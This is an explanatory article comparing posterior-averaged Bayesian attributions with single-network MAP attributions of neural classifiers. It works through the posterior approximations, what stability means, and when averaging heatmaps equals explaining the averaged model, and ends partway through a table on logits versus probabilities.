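# Posterior-averaged Bayesian explanations and MAP explanations of neural classifiers: how they differ and which is more stable

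## What are a MAP explanation and a Bayesian explanation?

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a recording of mains voltage, to one of a fixed set of classes. The network may have millions of weights, and inspecting them does not readily show why it classified a particular photograph as "castle". The most common way to try to explain such a result is an attribution, which gives each input feature (each pixel, for an image) a score for how much it contributed to the network's output on that input. The scores can be laid over the image as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

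Most attributions come from a single trained network. These are called MAP explanations, after maximum a posteriori, the statistical term for the most probable setting of the weights. Many other settings fit the training data about as well, so a Bayesian explanation samples some of them, computes an attribution under each, and summarises the results, usually by averaging. One reason to do this is that the average should be more stable. If an engineer retrains a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, the heatmap can change a good deal while the accuracy barely changes. Whether averaging fixes this is a separate question from whether the more stable heatmap is also more accurate, though it is easy to confuse the two.

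### One set of weights, or a distribution over them

Write $f(x; w)$ for a network with weights $w$ applied to an input $x$. Its output is one real number per class, the logit $f_c(x; w)$ for class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=c \mid x, w) = \frac{\exp f_c(x; w)}{\sum_k \exp f_k(x; w)}$$

Given a training set $D$ of labelled examples, the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels as they actually are. The prior $p(w)$ expresses how plausible a weight setting is before anyone looks at the data. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior:

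$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'}$$

The integral in the denominator runs over every possible weight setting, and nobody can compute it for a network of realistic size. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with an approximation $q(w)$, such as a collection of separately trained networks or a Gaussian fitted around one trained network. In this literature, "posterior" nearly always means such an approximation, which can be poor. Pituk et al. (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, found that several popular approximations fail to update consistently and forget old data when new data arrive in sequence, which a true posterior would not do.

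The MAP estimate is the peak of the posterior:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \left[ \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) \right]$$

This describes ordinary training. Wilson (2020) explains in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that, for a softmax classifier, the first term is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed and the second acts as a regulariser. With a Gaussian prior, the regulariser is the squared penalty on the weights known as weight decay. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) show in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* that adding a penalty of $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the mean loss over $M$ examples corresponds to a prior with precision (one over the variance) $M\gamma$. For example, with 10,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the prior on every weight has variance 1.

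In practice, papers use "the MAP solution" to mean the weights a training run ended with. These weights depend on the random seed, because the loss surface of a deep network has many local optima and a run stops in or near one of them. Strictly, the MAP estimate depends only on the data, the prior and the architecture, so changing the seed does not change it.

Wilson is blunt that MAP estimation, for all its priors and posteriors, "is not at all Bayesian", because it bets everything on one hypothesis. What makes a method Bayesian, on his account, is marginalisation: using every weight setting, in proportion to its posterior probability. Applied to predictions, this gives the posterior predictive:

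$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

How much this differs from a single network's prediction depends on the shape of the posterior. If nearly all the probability is concentrated near $\hat{w}$, and the networks there behave alike, the two predictions will almost agree. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that the opposite is typical of deep networks, because the data leave the weights underdetermined and many different settings perform well.

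### How an attribution scores the features

An attribution method takes a network with weights $w$ and an input $x$ and returns a vector $R(x; w)$ with one score per feature. The Bayesian treatment affects the explanation only through $w$.

The simplest method is the input gradient, $\nabla_x f_c(x; w)$, which measures how fast the logit changes when a pixel changes slightly. The gradient of the probability has a defect, which *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) explains. By the chain rule, it equals $p_c\,[\nabla_x f_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x f_k]$, where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. This shrinks to zero as $p_c$ approaches 0 or 1, so a very confident network would get a nearly blank map. A common variant of the input gradient multiplies it by the input, feature by feature. In a linear model without an offset, that product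 is exactly what each feature adds to the logit.

SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many copies of $x$ with random noise added to each. It is an average of maps, but the noise goes into the input while the weights stay put, so it is not a Bayesian explanation. Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness, saturation: a feature may be so plainly present that a little more of it makes no difference, in which case its gradient is near zero however much it matters. The method picks a baseline $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of features (a black image, say) and accumulates gradients along the straight line from there to the input:

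$$R(x; w) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_x f_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}); w)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and works backwards through the network. Its basic rule, LRP-0, divides the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed in the forward pass. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight from $i$ to $j$, then $R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores should add up to the output. Grad-CAM works at a single convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds them together. The resulting heatmap is coarser, so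 it has less fine detail that could be wrong.

SHAP scores features using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, over all possible orders of adding the features. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of features, so implementations approximate the score. Occlusion is a cruder method that slides a blank window across the input and records how far the class probability drops at each position.

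### From a distribution over weights to a distribution over heatmaps

Fix the input, the class and the attribution method. Then $R(x; w)$ is simply a function of the weights, and a probability distribution over $w$ carries over to the heatmaps. To draw a heatmap from the resulting distribution, draw a weight setting from the posterior and compute its attribution. More formally, the probability that the heatmap falls in some set $A$ is the posterior probability of all the weight settings whose heatmaps fall in $A$:

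$$P_x(A) = p(\{w : R(x; w) \in A\} \mid D)$$

Statisticians call this the push-forward of the posterior through $R$. (SmoothGrad and sampled versions of SHAP bring some randomness of their own, which a full treatment has to add in.)

The posterior-averaged explanation is the mean of this distribution, estimated in practice from $S$ draws:

$$\bar{R}(x) = \int R(x; w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x; w^{(s)})$$

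The MAP explanation is $R(x; \hat{w})$. The same integral reduces to this term when all the probability is on the single setting $\hat{w}$. The two explanations therefore differ only in how much of the posterior they use, and using a MAP explanation amounts to assuming that the posterior has zero spread.

Explanations from different posterior draws can differ substantially. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi drew three weight settings from an approximate posterior for a network that recognises faults in mains voltage, and applied all three to a signal that contained both a flicker and a sag (a temporary dip). All three labelled the signal correctly, with similar confidence, but their attributions differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both had driven the decision. This is one hand-picked signal, so it shows only that such disagreement can happen even when the predictions agree.

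The idea of a Bayesian explanation predates the name. Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2020), in *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, measured how much input gradients vary when parts of a network drop out at random, to see which image features a polyp detector relied on with confidence. In June 2020, Bykov, Müller and colleagues treated relevance as a random variable that follows from the posterior in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, and worked this out for LRP under the name Bayesian LRP. They presented the approach as applicable to any attribution method and any approximate posterior. In August 2020, *On Feature Relevance Uncertainty* proposed much the same combination of LRP with random dropout. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) developed the general framework further in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, adding a theoretical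 argument for the plain average and a way to cluster the sampled heatmaps. The journal version appeared in September 2025.

The term "Bayesian explanation" has no settled definition. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) define it as the expected relevance under the posterior, which is the mean above. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi use "B-explanation" for a percentile of the distribution. In the journal version of their paper, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) give a formula for the whole distribution of relevance that, read literally, is the formula for its mean. Their comparison map uses the average of the weights, so it also differs slightly from a MAP explanation. The two are the same when the approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained network, but in general the map at the average weights, the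 map at the most probable weights and the average of the maps are three different maps.

### A classifier with two features

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two explanations. A linear classifier has two classes, one with logit $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and the other with its logit fixed at zero. The input is $x = (1, 2)$. Three draws from the posterior give the weights below, and the first draw is also the MAP estimate. The attribution is gradient times input, so feature $i$ scores $w_i x_i$.

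| Weight setting | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Logit | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw (MAP) | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Second draw | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Third draw | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

All three settings give the input the same logit, and hence the same probability of about 0.98, but the two explanations rank the features differently. In the MAP explanation, feature 1 contributes three times as much as feature 2, while in the posterior-averaged explanation, feature 2 scores higher (2.6 against 1.4). Each score has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is a reason not to rely on either ranking. The three draws count equally in the mean because more probable settings are already more likely to be drawn from the posterior.

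Because the scores here are linear in the weights, averaging the weights first gives the same answer, $(1.4 \times 1,\ 1.3 \times 2) = (1.4, 2.6)$. In a deep network, the scores are generally not linear in the weights, so averaging the weights first would generally give a different answer.

### Four things "stable" can mean

Claims that Bayesian explanations are more stable are ambiguous, because "stable" can refer to at least four properties, and a method can have one without the others.

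The main question is how stable explanations are from one training run to the next. Woerl and colleagues write the final weights as $T(w_0, D)$, where $w_0$ is the random starting point and $T$ is the training procedure with its random ordering of batches. They hold the data $D$ fixed and ask how much the heatmap for one input varies with the starting point and batch order. This variation should worry someone who wants to learn about the data from the heatmap, since neither source of randomness has anything to do with the data.

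The exact posterior average does not depend on $w_0$ or $T$, so retraining would not change it. The same is true of the exact MAP estimate if the posterior has a single highest peak. In practice, both are approximated, the MAP estimate by one network from one training run and the posterior average by a sample from an approximate posterior. Theory about exact posteriors does not determine which approximation is more stable.

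Input stability is how little an explanation changes when the network stays fixed and the input changes slightly. Carbone and colleagues measure it as the share of the most relevant pixels that the heatmaps before and after the change have in common. Input stability doesn't guarantee run-to-run stability. The toy classifier's plain input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ for every input, so under any one weight setting it stays the same when the input changes, but it varies widely across the three settings.

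An explanation can also be stable across resampled training data, meaning that it changes little when the model is retrained on a new data set from the same source. A posterior describes which weights are plausible given the data already collected. Averaging over it does not average over the other data sets that might have been collected, each of which would give a new posterior.

The MAP explanation is more stable in the last sense, stability across repeated posterior sampling. A deterministic attribution method always gives the same attribution map for one fixed network, whereas a posterior average over a finite number of draws changes with the draws. In the toy example, the standard error of each mean score is $1.4/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.8$. Since the two scores always add up to 4, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.6. The gap is only 1.2, so another three draws could easily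 reverse the ranking.

More draws shrink this error, and Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, bound it. For heatmaps with $N$ entries scaled between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every entry of the sampled mean lies within

$$W_1(P_x, Q_x) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2S}}$$

of the exact posterior mean. With 640 entries, 100 independent draws and 95% confidence, the second term comes to about 0.23. That is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors should be a good deal smaller. The first term is the Wasserstein distance between the exact distribution of heatmaps, $P_x$, and the approximate one, $Q_x$: roughly, how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. It does not depend on $S$. An average over thousands of draws can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable and still settle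 on the wrong map, if the approximate posterior is wrong.

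## How are explanations sampled from a posterior in practice?

Most of the practical work in producing a posterior-averaged explanation lies in choosing and fitting the approximate posterior. The procedure itself is short:

1. Fit an approximation $q(w)$ to the posterior, or build one around an ordinary trained network.
2. Draw $S$ weight settings from $q(w)$.
3. Compute one attribution under each setting, always for the same input and the same class.
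4. Combine the $S$ maps pixel by pixel, usually by taking the mean.

The class has to stay fixed in step 3 because different draws may predict different classes, and averaging maps for "castle" with maps for "church" would explain neither class.

Bykov and colleagues report that the method requires computing $S$ attributions, plus sorting $S$ values per pixel if the user wants percentiles. In their experience, 100 draws give a stable estimate of how much the maps vary. That many draws require 100 forward and backward passes for an input gradient, instead of one, and 5,000 for integrated gradients with 50 steps along the path. The user fits the approximation only once, since the same draws serve for every image, but fitting takes anywhere from zero to tens of millions of passes through the training data.

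### Sampling around one trained network

The Laplace approximation starts after ordinary training has finished. At a peak of the posterior the log density has zero slope, so to second order it is a constant minus a quadratic, which is the log of a Gaussian:

$$q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\hat{w}, H^{-1}), \qquad H = -\nabla_w^2 \left[ \log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) \right]_{w = \hat{w}}$$

The matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. The draws stay close to $\hat{w}$ in directions where the loss rises steeply and can move far from it in flat directions. Because $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, a final layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,000 classes would alone need about 17 trillion entries. Implementations therefore simplify $H$, for example by keeping only the diagonal. The KFAC version, which Bykov and colleagues used, approximates each layer's block by the Kronecker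 product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For the same final layer, these two matrices have about 18 million entries in total.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's activations to zero on each training pass, which reduces the network's dependence on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each pass uses a different random subnetwork. Zeroing a unit's activation has the same effect as zeroing its outgoing weights, so each random choice of units to drop, called a mask, amounts to a weight setting. The mask has to stay fixed while one attribution is computed, or the steps of integrated gradients would come from different networks. Bykov and colleagues applied this method without retraining to VGG16, a standard image classifier with about 138 million weights.

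The weakness of dropout is that the engineer largely sets the spread of the draws by choosing the dropout rate. A real posterior would narrow as data accumulate, but the distribution over dropout masks is the same whether the network was trained on a thousand images or a million.

Variational inference makes the spread something the network learns. In its common mean-field form, every weight gets its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and a draw is $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$ with $\varepsilon_i$ standard Gaussian noise. Training maximises

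$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the first term rewards draws that fit the data and the second penalises $q$ for straying from the prior $p(w)$. (KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.) This doubles the number of trainable parameters. The training is also noisy, and Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, use a variant called Flipout that makes it faster and more stable.

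SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights the optimiser visits late in training. After the network has reached a good solution, training continues at a fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the low-loss region instead of converging. SWAG saves snapshots of the weights during this phase. The Gaussian's mean is the average of the snapshots, and its covariance combines a diagonal with a low-rank part built from a few recent snapshots. The method requires some further epochs (passes through the training data) and storage for those recent snapshots.

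These four methods each describe the weights around a single solution and cannot reach a different basin. For this reason, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, expect Laplace and variational Gaussians to miss a large space of good solutions. NoiseGrad also perturbs one network's weights, but its noise does not approximate any posterior.

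### Reaching further: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and deep ensembles

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows its motion over many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for numerical error. A chain of these iterations yields samples from the true posterior if it runs long enough.

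Running HMC for long enough takes a lot of computation. Izmailov and colleagues ran it on a 20-layer image classifier, using 40,960 images from the CIFAR-10 data set and 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains of 290 iterations. Each iteration took 70,248 steps, and every step needed a gradient over all the images. The total was about 61 million epochs, while ordinary training of such a network takes perhaps a few hundred. They present HMC as a way to check faster methods and do not recommend it for everyday use.

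To see how widely one chain explores the posterior, Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation within each chain to the variation across all the chains pooled. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set varied nearly as much within a single chain as across the pool, but some weights differed greatly from chain to chain. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so they conclude that the posterior has wide connected regions containing networks that predict quite differently. One chain therefore covers much more of the posterior than a Gaussian around one solution does, but not all of it.

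A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points, and their final weights are used as draws from the posterior. Separate runs usually end in different basins of the loss. The method needs no new mathematics or software, but each extra draw requires a full training run. Bykov and colleagues trained 100 small networks for 20 epochs each, or 2,000 epochs in all, compared with 100 epochs for the single network behind their Laplace approximation. Most ensembles are far smaller. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, for example, used five networks.

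| Approximation | Cost beyond one ordinary training run | Where the draws lie |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Estimating the curvature | Around one solution |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network already has dropout | Around one solution |
| Variational inference | Twice the parameters, often longer training | Around one solution |
| SWAG | Some further epochs, plus stored snapshots | Around one solution |
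| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Millions of epochs | A wide connected region per chain |
| Deep ensemble | One training run per extra member | Usually several basins |

The last column matters for stability, because an average confined to one basin can still change when retraining lands in another.

### Why heatmaps can be averaged and weights cannot

When the draws come from separate training runs, the choice of what to average matters. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In one training run, the first hidden unit responds to $x_1$ and the second to $x_2$. In another run, the units are swapped, along with their outgoing weights. The two networks compute the same function, and for positive inputs both have the input gradient $(2, -1)$, so the average of the two attributions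 is also $(2, -1)$.

Averaging the weights gives each hidden unit incoming weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and an outgoing weight of 0.5, so for positive inputs the averaged network computes $0.5(x_1 + x_2)$. Its gradient is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which differs from the gradients of both original networks.

Reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 64 units has $64!$ orderings, or about $10^{89}$, and under the usual Gaussian prior they all have the same posterior density. The exact posterior mean of the weights would therefore give every unit in a layer identical incoming weights, and the resulting network would be useless as a classifier. The exact posterior mean of the heatmaps does not have this problem, because each pixel refers to the same image position in every network.

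Averaging explanations of individual neurons has the same problem as averaging weights. If unit 12 responds to wheels in one network and to fur in another, the average relevance of "unit 12" is meaningless unless the units are first matched across networks. Grad-CAM doesn't need this matching, even though it uses a hidden layer, because it sums that layer's feature maps within each network, and the order of the units doesn't affect the sum.

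Averaging weights is much safer within one basin, because units stay in the same places across draws. SWAG depends on this. It also allowed Bykov and colleagues to compare their averaged maps with a map at the average weights for Laplace and dropout, which would make little sense for an ensemble.

Heatmaps from different networks can have different scales, even though they cover the same pixels. If one network's logits are ten times as large as the others', its gradients will dominate the mean. Rescaling each map before averaging prevents this but also changes what the average measures.

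### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Many of the results on averaged explanations come from ensembles, so it matters whether an ensemble approximates a posterior. The earliest work on deep ensembles presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this contrast is mistaken and that ensembles are a good way to do Bayesian model averaging.

Wilson makes the case by treating the posterior predictive as an integral to be estimated with a handful of evaluations. When two weight settings make similar predictions, the second adds little to the estimate. A method confined to one basin may draw many such near-duplicates, while an ensemble places each of its few points somewhere different. He writes that for this purpose "we do not need samples from a posterior". He adds that an ensemble's members converge on one hypothesis as data accumulate, as a posterior does, whereas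 some other ensemble methods combine models to represent something no single member could. He also concedes that methods confined to one basin might do better than ensembles given the same computing budget.

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) spells out the approximation this implies. It replaces the posterior with equal point masses at the local optima that the training runs found:

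$$q(w) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \delta(w - \hat{w}_m)$$

The objection to deep ensembles is that their members are optima, not posterior draws, however many are trained. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove this in a simplified setting with smooth gradient descent and a countable number of local minima. A member ends in a given minimum with probability equal to the share of random starting points that lead there, which does not depend on the posterior. They conclude that an ensemble is not a Bayesian procedure "in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

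Suppose basin A holds 90% of the posterior probability and basin B holds 10%, but half of all starting points lead to each. If a heatmap pixel scores 1 for networks in A and 0 for networks in B, its posterior average is 0.9, but a very large ensemble will give 0.5. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) lists this incorrect weighting among the ways an ensemble can go wrong. It also lists runs converging on the same peak and the ensemble missing good models near a peak.

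D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, try to fix the method by adding a term to the training updates that pushes members apart. They show that with the right form of repulsion, the members converge to the posterior as their number grows. Pushing weights apart isn't quite enough, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, as with the swapped hidden units above. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also propose a version that pushes the networks' outputs apart.

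Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) give a different argument for ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*. Empirical Bayes is a family of methods that learn the prior from the data. They prove that if the prior may take any form, the best one puts all its probability on weight settings with the maximum likelihood. Because these settings all have the same likelihood, the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble of such settings is then an exact Bayesian average under a learned prior.

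The proof is correct, but it shows less than the title suggests. It assumes that every member reaches the global maximum of the likelihood, which may not happen in real training runs. It also holds for any distribution over those maxima, including one concentrated on a single point, so one trained network is an exact Bayesian average too. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer an averaged explanation to a MAP explanation.

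Wild and colleagues have the stronger argument about the definition, at least if "Bayesian" means targeting the posterior for a fixed prior, but the best evidence on the practical question favours Wilson. Izmailov and colleagues compared the predictions of less computationally demanding methods with those from HMC, and found that deep ensembles were closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference was, though still clearly different from it. They compared predicted probabilities, and heatmaps can differ even where those agree, as the heatmaps did for the signal with a flicker and a sag.

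The theoretically sounder variants also have trouble beating plain ensembles. Wild and colleagues tested two variants with guaranteed convergence on eight small regression data sets, and no method was consistently best. They attribute this to ensembles having few members while the loss has very many minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members each ended up alone in a minimum whichever method was used, so repulsion between members could change little. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) adds that part of the case for ensembles doesn't depend on a Bayesian interpretation, because for the usual convex losses, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the members.

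Whether an ensemble is labelled Bayesian makes little difference to how stable its explanations are from run to run. Wild and colleagues derive a limit that depends on how the starting weights are drawn, but not on any particular seed, so the average heatmap should settle on a fixed map as the ensemble grows. In general, that map won't be the posterior average.

### How well the approximations work, and on how large a network

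In recent comparisons, no method was best overall. Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, compared mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten models. They tested each method on predicting which proteins bind to a genetic sequence and on identifying cell types from gene activity, and repeated each experiment with five seeds. Variational inference gave the most informative uncertainties. When they cut one cell type from 2,673 training examples to 587, the standard deviation of variational inference's predictions for that type rose nearly fiftyfold on average. The ensemble's roughly doubled, and dropout's did not change.

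Variational inference was also the hardest to train. It needed many more epochs, and on one task, one of the five seeds reached an accuracy of only 0.65, while the other four reached 0.92 to 0.95. Accuracy under dropout and ensembles varied by less than 0.03. This sensitivity to the seed makes variational inference a poor choice for explanations that need to stay consistent across retraining.

The methods can also differ in which inputs they rate as uncertain. Saran and colleagues ranked test examples by uncertainty and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the simpler sequence tasks, each pair of methods had a median tau between 0.51 and 0.78. On the balanced cell data, dropout had a tau of 0.12 with variational inference and −0.12 with the ensemble. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich also found that dropout's uncertainty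 hardly changed on a toy problem when they gave the network a higher noise level for its inputs, while Flipout's and the ensemble's rose. Neither comparison involved heatmaps, but both suggest that the choice of approximation could substantially change a Bayesian explanation.

A better approximation of the posterior does not always give more accurate predictions. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, HMC was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images, but less accurate than a single conventionally trained network on heavily corrupted images.

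Most of these networks are small. Saran and colleagues' classifiers have either two convolutional layers or two dense layers of ten units. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich used an 18-layer network for images of clothing, but made only its last block of layers random. The VGG16 experiment used a much larger network, but the standard VGG16 has dropout only in the large layers near the output, so all 100 sampled networks share the same convolutional filters.

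For still larger models, the usual compromise is to treat only a small part of the network as uncertain. Last-layer Laplace fits its Gaussian to the final layer and freezes the rest. Low-rank versions are used with a common method of fine-tuning large language models, which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds a trained product of two thin matrices to each. Only the thin matrices are treated as uncertain, so a rank-8 update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 65,000 uncertain weights instead of 17 million. Both methods make a Laplace approximation feasible for models with billions of weights by assuming there is no uncertainty about nearly all of them.

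In last-layer Laplace, the logit is $f_c(x) = \sum_j v_{cj} h_j(x)$, where the $h_j$ are the frozen features and the $v_{cj}$ are the final-layer weights. Its input gradient, $\sum_j v_{cj} \nabla_x h_j(x)$, is linear in those weights. Because the Gaussian posterior is centred at the trained weights, the average gradient over the posterior is the gradient of the trained network. The same holds for gradient times input and for integrated gradients of the logit. For these methods, last-layer Laplace can show how much the scores vary, but its posterior-averaged explanation is the MAP explanation, so retraining will change both by the same amount.

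## Is the average of the explanations the explanation of the averaged model?

Outside last-layer Laplace, it matters more whether an attribution is linear in the function it explains than whether it is linear in the weights.

A Bayesian classifier predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks, while an averaged heatmap is made by explaining each network separately and averaging the resulting heatmaps. If explaining the averaged output gives the same heatmap, the averaged heatmap explains the classifier that makes the predictions. Otherwise it only summarises how the individual networks work, which people might never use on their own.

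### When the order makes no difference

Bykov and colleagues treat an attribution method as an operator $T_x$, which takes a function and returns one score per feature at the input $x$. Their Lemma 3.1 has two conditions. The operator must be linear, so that $T_x[af + bg] = a\,T_x[f] + b\,T_x[g]$, and it must not depend on the weights except through the function they produce. Then

$$T_x\big[\mathbb{E}_w f(\cdot\,; w)\big] = \mathbb{E}_w\big[T_x f(\cdot\,; w)\big] = \mathbb{E}_w[R(x; w)]$$

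For $S$ sampled networks, the proof is one application of linearity:

$$T_x\Big[\frac{1}{S}\sum_s f_s\Big] = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s T_x[f_s]$$

For a continuous posterior, the sum becomes an integral, and moving a gradient inside an integral requires that the gradients don't grow too large. Bykov and colleagues don't discuss this condition, but it holds for a ReLU network with a Gaussian posterior, because the gradient's norm is at most the product of the weight matrices' norms, which has a finite average.

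Theorem 3.1 applies the lemma to input gradients, integrated gradients and, in ReLU networks, LRP-0. Both gradient methods qualify because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, but integrated gradients also require every network to use the same baseline $\bar{x}$. The theorem holds for all inputs except a set of zero volume, where a ReLU is exactly at its kink for a non-negligible share of the posterior.

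LRP-0 is the surprising case, because it passes relevance back through each layer's weights and so seems to depend on them directly. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives a short derivation that resolves this. Let $z_j$ be the value of neuron $j$ and $g_j$ the derivative of the output with respect to it, and suppose that the neuron's relevance is $R_j = z_j g_j$. The rule then gives a neuron $i$ in the layer below, with activation $a_i$, the relevance

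$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j$$

The last sum is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_i$, so the relevance is again a value times a derivative. A ReLU preserves this pattern because an active unit passes the value and derivative through unchanged, and an inactive unit has value zero. The output layer also fits the pattern, so LRP-0 produces $x \odot \nabla_x f$ at the pixels, which depends only on the function. Here, a bias counts as one more input to its neuron. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), ReLU must be the network's only nonlinearity for this result to hold.

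Averaging the maps also saves memory, because a program can load and explain one network at a time. Explaining the averaged function directly would require holding every sampled network in memory at once.

### Shapley values

Shapley values are also linear in the function they explain. They are computed from a payoff $v(S)$ for each set $S$ of features, usually the expected output $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ when those features keep their values from $x$ and the rest vary. This expectation is linear in $f$, and a Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of differences between payoffs. *Explaining the Uncertain* (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) proves that the mean of the Shapley values of a random function equals the Shapley values of its mean, and uses this result to explain Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. *Explaining a Series of Models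 by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) makes the same point for ensembles, where the Shapley values of a plain average of $k$ models are the plain average of the models' Shapley values.

For the average of the networks' maps to match the averaged model's map, the networks must use the same output, features and reference data for filling in absent features. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that Shapley values computed against a reference data set are the average of those computed against each reference point. So if each network has its own reference set, the averaged map pairs each network only with its own data, while the explanation of the averaged model against the pooled data pairs every network with every set. With sampled approximations such as SHAP, the networks must also share the same sampled feature orders, or the two maps will differ by sampling error.

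Only the mean can be swapped in this way. Chau and colleagues also prove that the variance of a feature's Shapley value generally differs from the Shapley value of the prediction's variance. In the earlier two-feature classifier, all three draws gave a logit of 4.0, so the full prediction had zero variance. A Shapley attribution of that variance would give each feature a score of zero, though each feature's own score has a variance of about 2.

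### Logits or probabilities?

The posterior predictive averages probabilities, but most saliency maps explain logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, note that a large fraction of saliency work explains logits, and the original version of Grad-CAM does too. Averaging logit maps explains the mean logit, which is a different predictor from the posterior predictive.

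Suppose there are two posterior samples of a two-class network. Sample A has the logit $6x_1$, sample B has the logit $x_2$, and the other class has its logit fixed at zero, so the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function $\sigma$. At $x = (1, 1)$, sample A gives a probability of 0.998 and sample B gives 0.731. The posterior predictive is 0.86, but applying the sigmoid to the mean logit of 3.5 gives 0.97. The attributions differ more:

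| Method | Output explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Mean logit | 3 | 0.5 |
| Input gradient | Mean probability | 0.007 | 0.098 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Mean logit | 3 | 0.5 |
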